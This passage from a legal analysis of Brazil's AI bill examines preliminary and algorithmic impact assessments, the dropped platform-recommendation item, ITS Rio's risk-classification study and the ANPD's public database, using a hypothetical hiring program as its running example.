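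The prohibitions would apply too. If a platform designed a feed to exploit teenagers' insecurities and this led them to harm themselves, the feed could fall under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Regulators would have to show that exploitation was the system's purpose, which is much harder than showing that it maximised viewing time. They could also require a report of a serious incident under article 42.

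Article 12 would let the ANPD order an algorithmic impact assessment for an individual system, provided it gives reasons. Its wording does not limit this power to systems already classed as high-risk. A platform would probably invoke article 77 against such an order. The ANPD could answer that an assessment only gathers information about a system and does not affect how content circulates. It would be in a weaker position if it tried to reclassify the feed as high-risk.

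### Attempts to restore the item

The Chamber could restore the item by amending the bill. In *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the deputies to restore the original wording. The coalition argued that the item would regulate a type of AI system rather than platforms. It cited studies showing that automated tools work less well in some languages, can discriminate and may influence behaviour. It also wanted stronger safeguards, particularly for children and older people. But its argument is mostly about content moderation, which the original wording does not mention, so a deputy who wanted to cover moderation would have to rewrite the item.

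The coalition's paper does not propose changing article 77. If the Chamber restored the item but left article 77 unchanged, platforms could argue that a general AI law is not the "specific legislation" the article requires. Deputies could avoid the dispute by deleting article 77 or adding an exception for the item. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no decision by the Chamber to restore the item.

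Congress has since regulated recommendations to minors. Law 15.211 of September 2025, the digital statute for children and adolescents, requires services that minors are likely to use to give parents tools to limit features such as autoplay and switch off personalised recommendations. It is the kind of separate statute that article 77 calls for, but it does not give adults similar control over their feeds.

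## Preliminary assessment, algorithmic impact assessment and the public database

A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk under article 14, whose entry on recruitment has no conditions. Before selling such a program, a software company could carry out a preliminary assessment to find its risk tier. The company would then have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which analyses the program's effects on fundamental rights and the measures for managing them. The ANPD would put the public part of that analysis in a database that anyone could consult.

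### The preliminary assessment

Article 12 allows any AI agent to assess a system before marketing or using it, so both the software company and the supermarket could assess the hiring program. They would compare its purpose with the prohibitions, the high-risk list and the list's exclusions. This would be easy for a hiring program. The supermarket could ask the software company for the information it needed, but the company could withhold trade secrets.

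An agent that did the assessment could receive better treatment under the penalty rules in article 50 and priority when an accredited body checks its compliance. It could also use the result as evidence that it met the bill's requirements on safety, transparency and ethics. Accepting the result as evidence is generous, because an assessment that places a system in a risk tier does not show that anyone has tested it. An agent petitioning a regulator to declare its system not high-risk would have to attach the assessment.

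These rewards suit a company that expects a low risk classification. A company that sells a hiring program has less to gain, because an honest assessment would prove that the company knew the program was high-risk before selling it.

Article 29 would make the assessment compulsory for developers of general-purpose and generative systems. If the hiring program ran on another company's language model, the model's developer would have to assess the model, but the company that turned it into a hiring program would not have to assess the program.

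### From duty to good practice

The preliminary assessment was a legal duty until 28 November 2024, when Gomes turned it into a "good practice". He presented the change as a partial acceptance of Senator Mara Gabrilli's amendment 146. By his own summary, her amendment had asked on this point only for a streamlined procedure for accepting foreign authorities' analyses in the preliminary assessment. In the same report he rejected Senator Mecias de Jesus's amendment 135, which proposed deleting the whole section on the assessment, saying the procedure was important for sorting systems by risk.

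On 3 December, Gomes explained why he had made it voluntary, writing that he had considerably relaxed the rules on both assessments to respect and encourage economic freedom.

The change left a contradiction, which Mecias de Jesus pointed out in amendment 171. Article 12 makes the preliminary assessment optional, but article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system to share it with the sectoral authority. Article 12 also lets that authority waive the assessment, which is unnecessary if the assessment is optional. He proposed removing both provisions, and Gomes refused. The most natural reading of article 25 is that a developer must share a preliminary assessment only if it has one. Otherwise the assessment would be mandatory for developers of high-risk systems, despite article 12.

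### The case for making it compulsory again

Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants article 12 to say that every AI agent "will carry out" the preliminary assessment, because agents need it to learn which duties apply to them. The coalition argues that this would not hold back innovation, since the bill already exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The coalition would let regulators simplify or waive the assessment for small companies and startups, but a small company that sold a high-risk system would still have the other high-risk duties. It fears that large groups could otherwise leave risky products to small firms and buy those firms later.

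CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil-society representatives that steers Brazil's internet policy, reached the same conclusion in a technical note. It argues that risk-based regulation transfers some of the work of identifying and managing risk from the state to companies, so releasing companies from the first part of that work is contradictory. The committee describes the assessment as a simple stage of development in which a company compares its system with the legal lists, perhaps on a form the regulator supplies.

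The committee would delete the paragraph that rewards the preliminary assessment as good practice, and would let regulators simplify the assessment but not waive it. The coalition would keep the rewards, which make less sense once the assessment is mandatory, but its waiver would spare a bakery, for example, from documenting the risks of its stock-forecasting software. A short form would be a small burden for most companies, so the economic freedom argument is weaker against the preliminary assessment than against the algorithmic impact assessment.

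### What triggers the impact assessment

Article 25 requires an impact assessment whenever a system or its use is high-risk, even if no one has done a preliminary assessment. Article 14 makes the hiring program high-risk whether or not anyone has classified it, so the software company would be breaking the law if it skipped the preliminary assessment and sold the program without analysing its impact.

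Regulators might not know about the system, because the bill has no general duty to notify an authority that a system exists, and a company that wrongly believes its system is low-risk has nothing to send. They would have to find it through a complaint, a report of a serious incident or their own inspections. The ANPD would also receive anonymous reports, which could help if an employee of the supermarket noticed that the program never shortlisted anyone over fifty.

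Once a regulator knew about the program, it would have adequate powers. A sectoral authority could call for a preliminary assessment or demand to see an existing one. The ANPD could use its article 12 powers to reclassify the program or order an impact assessment. A company that had never classified its program might argue that there was nothing to "reclassify". That argument would be weak for recruitment software, because Congress would have put recruitment on the high-risk list. It would be stronger for medical software, because a medical use is high-risk only if it poses a "relevant risk" to patients, and someone has to judge whether it does.

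### ITS Rio's test of the categories

*100 IA*, a study by the technology-policy institute ITS Rio, measured how often such judgements might arise by applying the bill's categories to 110 uses of AI in Brazil. The study is undated but cites a report from September 2024. It tested Gomes's draft of 7 June 2024 and noted that his July draft did not affect the results.

The researchers collected examples by writing to organisations in different industries, with help from the Brazilian AI association ABRIA, and by searching the national press. They recorded what problem each system addressed, how it worked, where it was developed and which industry it served. They then compared the uses with the thirteen high-risk categories in the draft.

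They found 38 uses, or 35%, that were potentially high-risk:

| High-risk category | Uses found |
|---|---|
| Health | 17 |
| Education and training | 5 |
| Administration of justice | 4 |
| Recruitment and management of workers | 3 |
| Investigations by administrative authorities | 3 |
| Access to essential services | 2 |
| Ranking of calls to essential services | 2 |
| Biometric identification and authentication | 2 |
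| Five other categories | 0 |

The study does not report how many uses would be prohibited. If none were, only the general duties would apply to the other 72 uses (65%).

ITS Rio compared its high-risk share of 35% with 18% in a similar European study and with the European Commission's 2021 estimate of 5% to 15%. It concluded that the bill would impose an exceptional regulatory burden. The comparison is weak because the institute warns that its sample does not represent the Brazilian market. Health accounted for 42% of the sample and farming for 25%, while human resources was among the three largest areas in the European study. If all 17 uses in the high-risk health category came from the health industry, health uses were only slightly more likely than the rest to be high-risk. Farming uses generally fell outside the high-risk list. The effect of this mix is hard to predict, but a sample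 with more hiring software and less farming software might have produced a higher figure.

The study is more useful on the unclear cases. One system analyses scans to calculate a cancer patient's radiation dose, and another, trained on books and articles, helps doctors keep up with research. The institute argues that both could count as assisting "diagnosis and medical procedures", although their risks are very different. The condition of relevant risk could separate them, but the company would have to apply it first. In education, the researchers could not easily classify software that personalises teaching or manages a school's administration. Gomes narrowed the education entry in November 2024, which probably settles the administrative software but leaves some doubt about personalised teaching. A compulsory preliminary assessment would help most in cases like these, because the company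 would at least have to write down its reasoning.

### Who assesses the hiring program's impact

Article 25 places the duty on "the developer or deployer" that puts a high-risk system on the market, taking into account its role in the supply chain. This clearly covers the software company, but the supermarket is a harder case because it uses the program without selling it. If the duty applied only to those who market a system, the mention of deployers would have little effect, so a regulator could reasonably expect the supermarket to assess its own use. The bill should make this explicit, because large employers could otherwise leave the whole analysis to a supplier that has never seen their applicants.

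The reseller would have to check that the program met the bill's governance requirements before it reached the market, but would not have to write an assessment. The supermarket would take on the developer's duties under article 18 if it changed a program's purpose, for instance by using interview-scheduling software to rank candidates.

The assessment must cover at least the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures that reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The software company might test whether the hiring program gives similar scores to equally qualified men and women. If women scored lower because the program penalised career breaks, the company could remove that factor and repeat the test. It would also have to consider the context of use, since a program that ranks cashiers fairly might rank warehouse workers unfairly.

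The company must finish the assessment before marketing the program and keep it up to date while the program is in use. At a minimum, it must revise the assessment after a significant change, such as retraining the program on new data. If an agent discovers an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights, it must immediately tell the sectoral authority, the other agents in the chain and, where necessary, the people affected.

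### Who sets the method and receives the result

The bill divides the rules on impact assessments between the ANPD and the sectoral authorities, and gives both a say on most points:

| Matter | ANPD | Sectoral authority |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and content | General rules, based on guidelines from CRIA, the regulators' forum | Criteria for its own field |
| Frequency of updates | General parameters | Rules for its own field |
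| Lighter requirements | Simplified assessments for certain types of agent, with the rest of the SIA | Flexibility according to an agent's role and context |
| Public participation | Decides when it is necessary, with the sectoral authorities | Decides when it is necessary, with the ANPD |

The developer must share its assessment with the sectoral authority, which analyses it. Article 25 sets no deadline for this and leaves the details to regulation. It does not require the authority's approval before a product is launched. The article places the duty to share only on the developer, so the supermarket might have to carry out an assessment without having to send it to anyone.

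It is also unclear which authority would receive an assessment of hiring software. ITS Rio matched recruitment with the CFA, the federal council that regulates professional administrators. If the government did not include an authority for recruitment in the SIA, the ANPD would probably receive the assessment under its residual role.

### What the public would see

Article 28 makes the conclusions of an impact assessment public, subject to trade secrets, but not necessarily the analysis behind them. The software company might publish that it had found and reduced a bias against women, but withhold the factors the program uses and perhaps the test results. Regulation would have to settle how much detail a conclusion needs and who decides whether a claim of secrecy is justified. The 2023 bill was more specific, requiring the published conclusions to describe the system's purpose and context,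 the measures against its risks and the remaining risk.

Public bodies would face stricter rules. If a city government used the program to hire nurses, article 23 would require it to publish any preliminary assessment in an accessible place, preferably its website. It would also have to stop using the program if it could not eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in the impact assessment. The same rules would apply to companies that run public services. Articles 25 to 28 do not require other private employers to stop in that situation, although they would still be liable for unlawful discrimination.

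### The overlap with data protection reports

Under Brazil's 2018 data protection law, the ANPD can already order a data protection impact report from the controller, the person or organisation that decides how to use personal data. The report must describe the types of data, how the controller collects and protects them, and what it does to reduce risk. An algorithmic impact assessment focuses on how the system affects people. For example, a hiring program could store applicants' data securely but still rank people from poor neighbourhoods unfairly.

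Article 27 allows an agent that has to write both documents to prepare them together. This would save work for a bank that built its own hiring program. In the supermarket's case, different companies might have to write the documents, because the supermarket would normally be the controller of its applicants' data while the software company assessed the program. The companies would need to exchange information, but the right to request it under article 25 doesn't cover trade secrets. The documents also differ in publication, because the data protection law has no general rule that makes a report's conclusions public.

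### What the Senate cut and what critics want back

The 2023 bill required the impact assessment to follow four stages: preparation, understanding the risks, reducing them and monitoring. It also listed what the assessment had to record, including the system's logic, its tests and the number of people it might affect. The Senate text keeps only a short set of minimum requirements. Gomes said ten amendments from six senators helped to remove requirements he called excessive.

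Public participation also weakened. The 2023 bill required agents to consult interested parties when updating their assessments, though it allowed a simplified procedure. Gomes wrote in November 2024 that participation would take place after the fact, under rules that gave sectoral authorities a larger role. Under article 25, regulators would decide when participation is necessary.

These provisions do not guarantee workers a part in the assessment. The supermarket could introduce the program without consulting its employees or their union, even if it also used the program to decide promotions. Gomes separately rejected amendments 180 and 188, which would have added human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary penalties to the bill's guidelines on protecting workers. He said those guidelines offered minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop the subject further. Workers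 would still have the right to human review that applies to any high-risk system, but only after the program had affected them.

Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) asked the deputies to restore a minimum assessment method very close to the one in the 2023 bill. The organisation argues that regulators need the assessment to check whether a company has met its other duties. If each industry had to wait for its own authority to write a method, enforcement would start late and at different times. A supplier acting in good faith could also be penalised for choosing a method that the regulator later found inadequate.

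Data Privacy Brasil also wants the ANPD to issue general rules before any sectoral authority regulates the details. This would prevent an authority from writing rules it soon had to change. But the proposal sets no deadline for the ANPD, so a delay would hold up every industry. A minimum method in the law would reduce that risk, because companies could start work without waiting for either regulator.

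The organisation would make public involvement compulsory unless the ANPD, working with the sectoral authorities, simplified or waived it. It would also give affected people a right to take part in both assessments, directly or through civil-society organisations. A union might be able to use this right on behalf of the supermarket's staff. Job applicants would be harder to represent, since most of them do not yet work there and may not know that the program exists.

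### The public database

Article 44 would require the ANPD to create and maintain a public database of high-risk AI with the sectoral authorities. It would contain the public documents from impact assessments, subject to trade secret protection and to Brazil's laws on data protection and access to information. Sectoral authorities could build their own databases in a compatible format that lets others use the data. For example, Anvisa could keep one for medical software, and the ANPD could draw on it for the central database.

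Gomes gave two accounts of how Senator Alessandro Vieira's amendment 134 affected this article. The amendment dealt with the public database and the information that public bodies must provide about their high-risk systems. On 28 November Gomes rejected it as too prescriptive for a law based on principles, and said the text already covered its proposals. On 3 December he listed it as partly accepted, crediting it with the sectoral authorities' role in creating the database, the reference to other laws and the permission for sectoral databases. He said he was correcting the record on amendments he had accepted without saying so, but his November report had expressly rejected this one.

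Gabrilli's amendment 146 proposed a single registration where a sectoral database exists, so that companies would not have to register twice. It would also have let the health regulator restrict some assessment documents to health professionals and services. Gomes said he had accepted part of the amendment to improve the sectoral authorities' role in registration. Article 44 includes neither the single registration nor the special rule for health.

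Article 44 does not require private companies to register their systems. The software company must share its impact assessment with the sectoral authority, which would presumably pass the public part to the ANPD. Regulation could add a registration procedure, but a company that never assessed its program would not appear in the database unless a regulator found it. By contrast, the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of most listed high-risk systems to register them before putting them on the market. As CGI.br notes, a provider must also register a listed system that it believes is not high-risk. Regulators can therefore use the EU database to find doubtful classifications, which they could not do with the Brazilian one.

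A rejected applicant could look up the hiring program in the Brazilian database and read the conclusions of its assessment, but would first need to know the program's name. Article 5 gives people a right to know that they are dealing with an automated system, but it does not expressly require the supermarket to name the program. Article 44 does not require the database to list the employers that use it.
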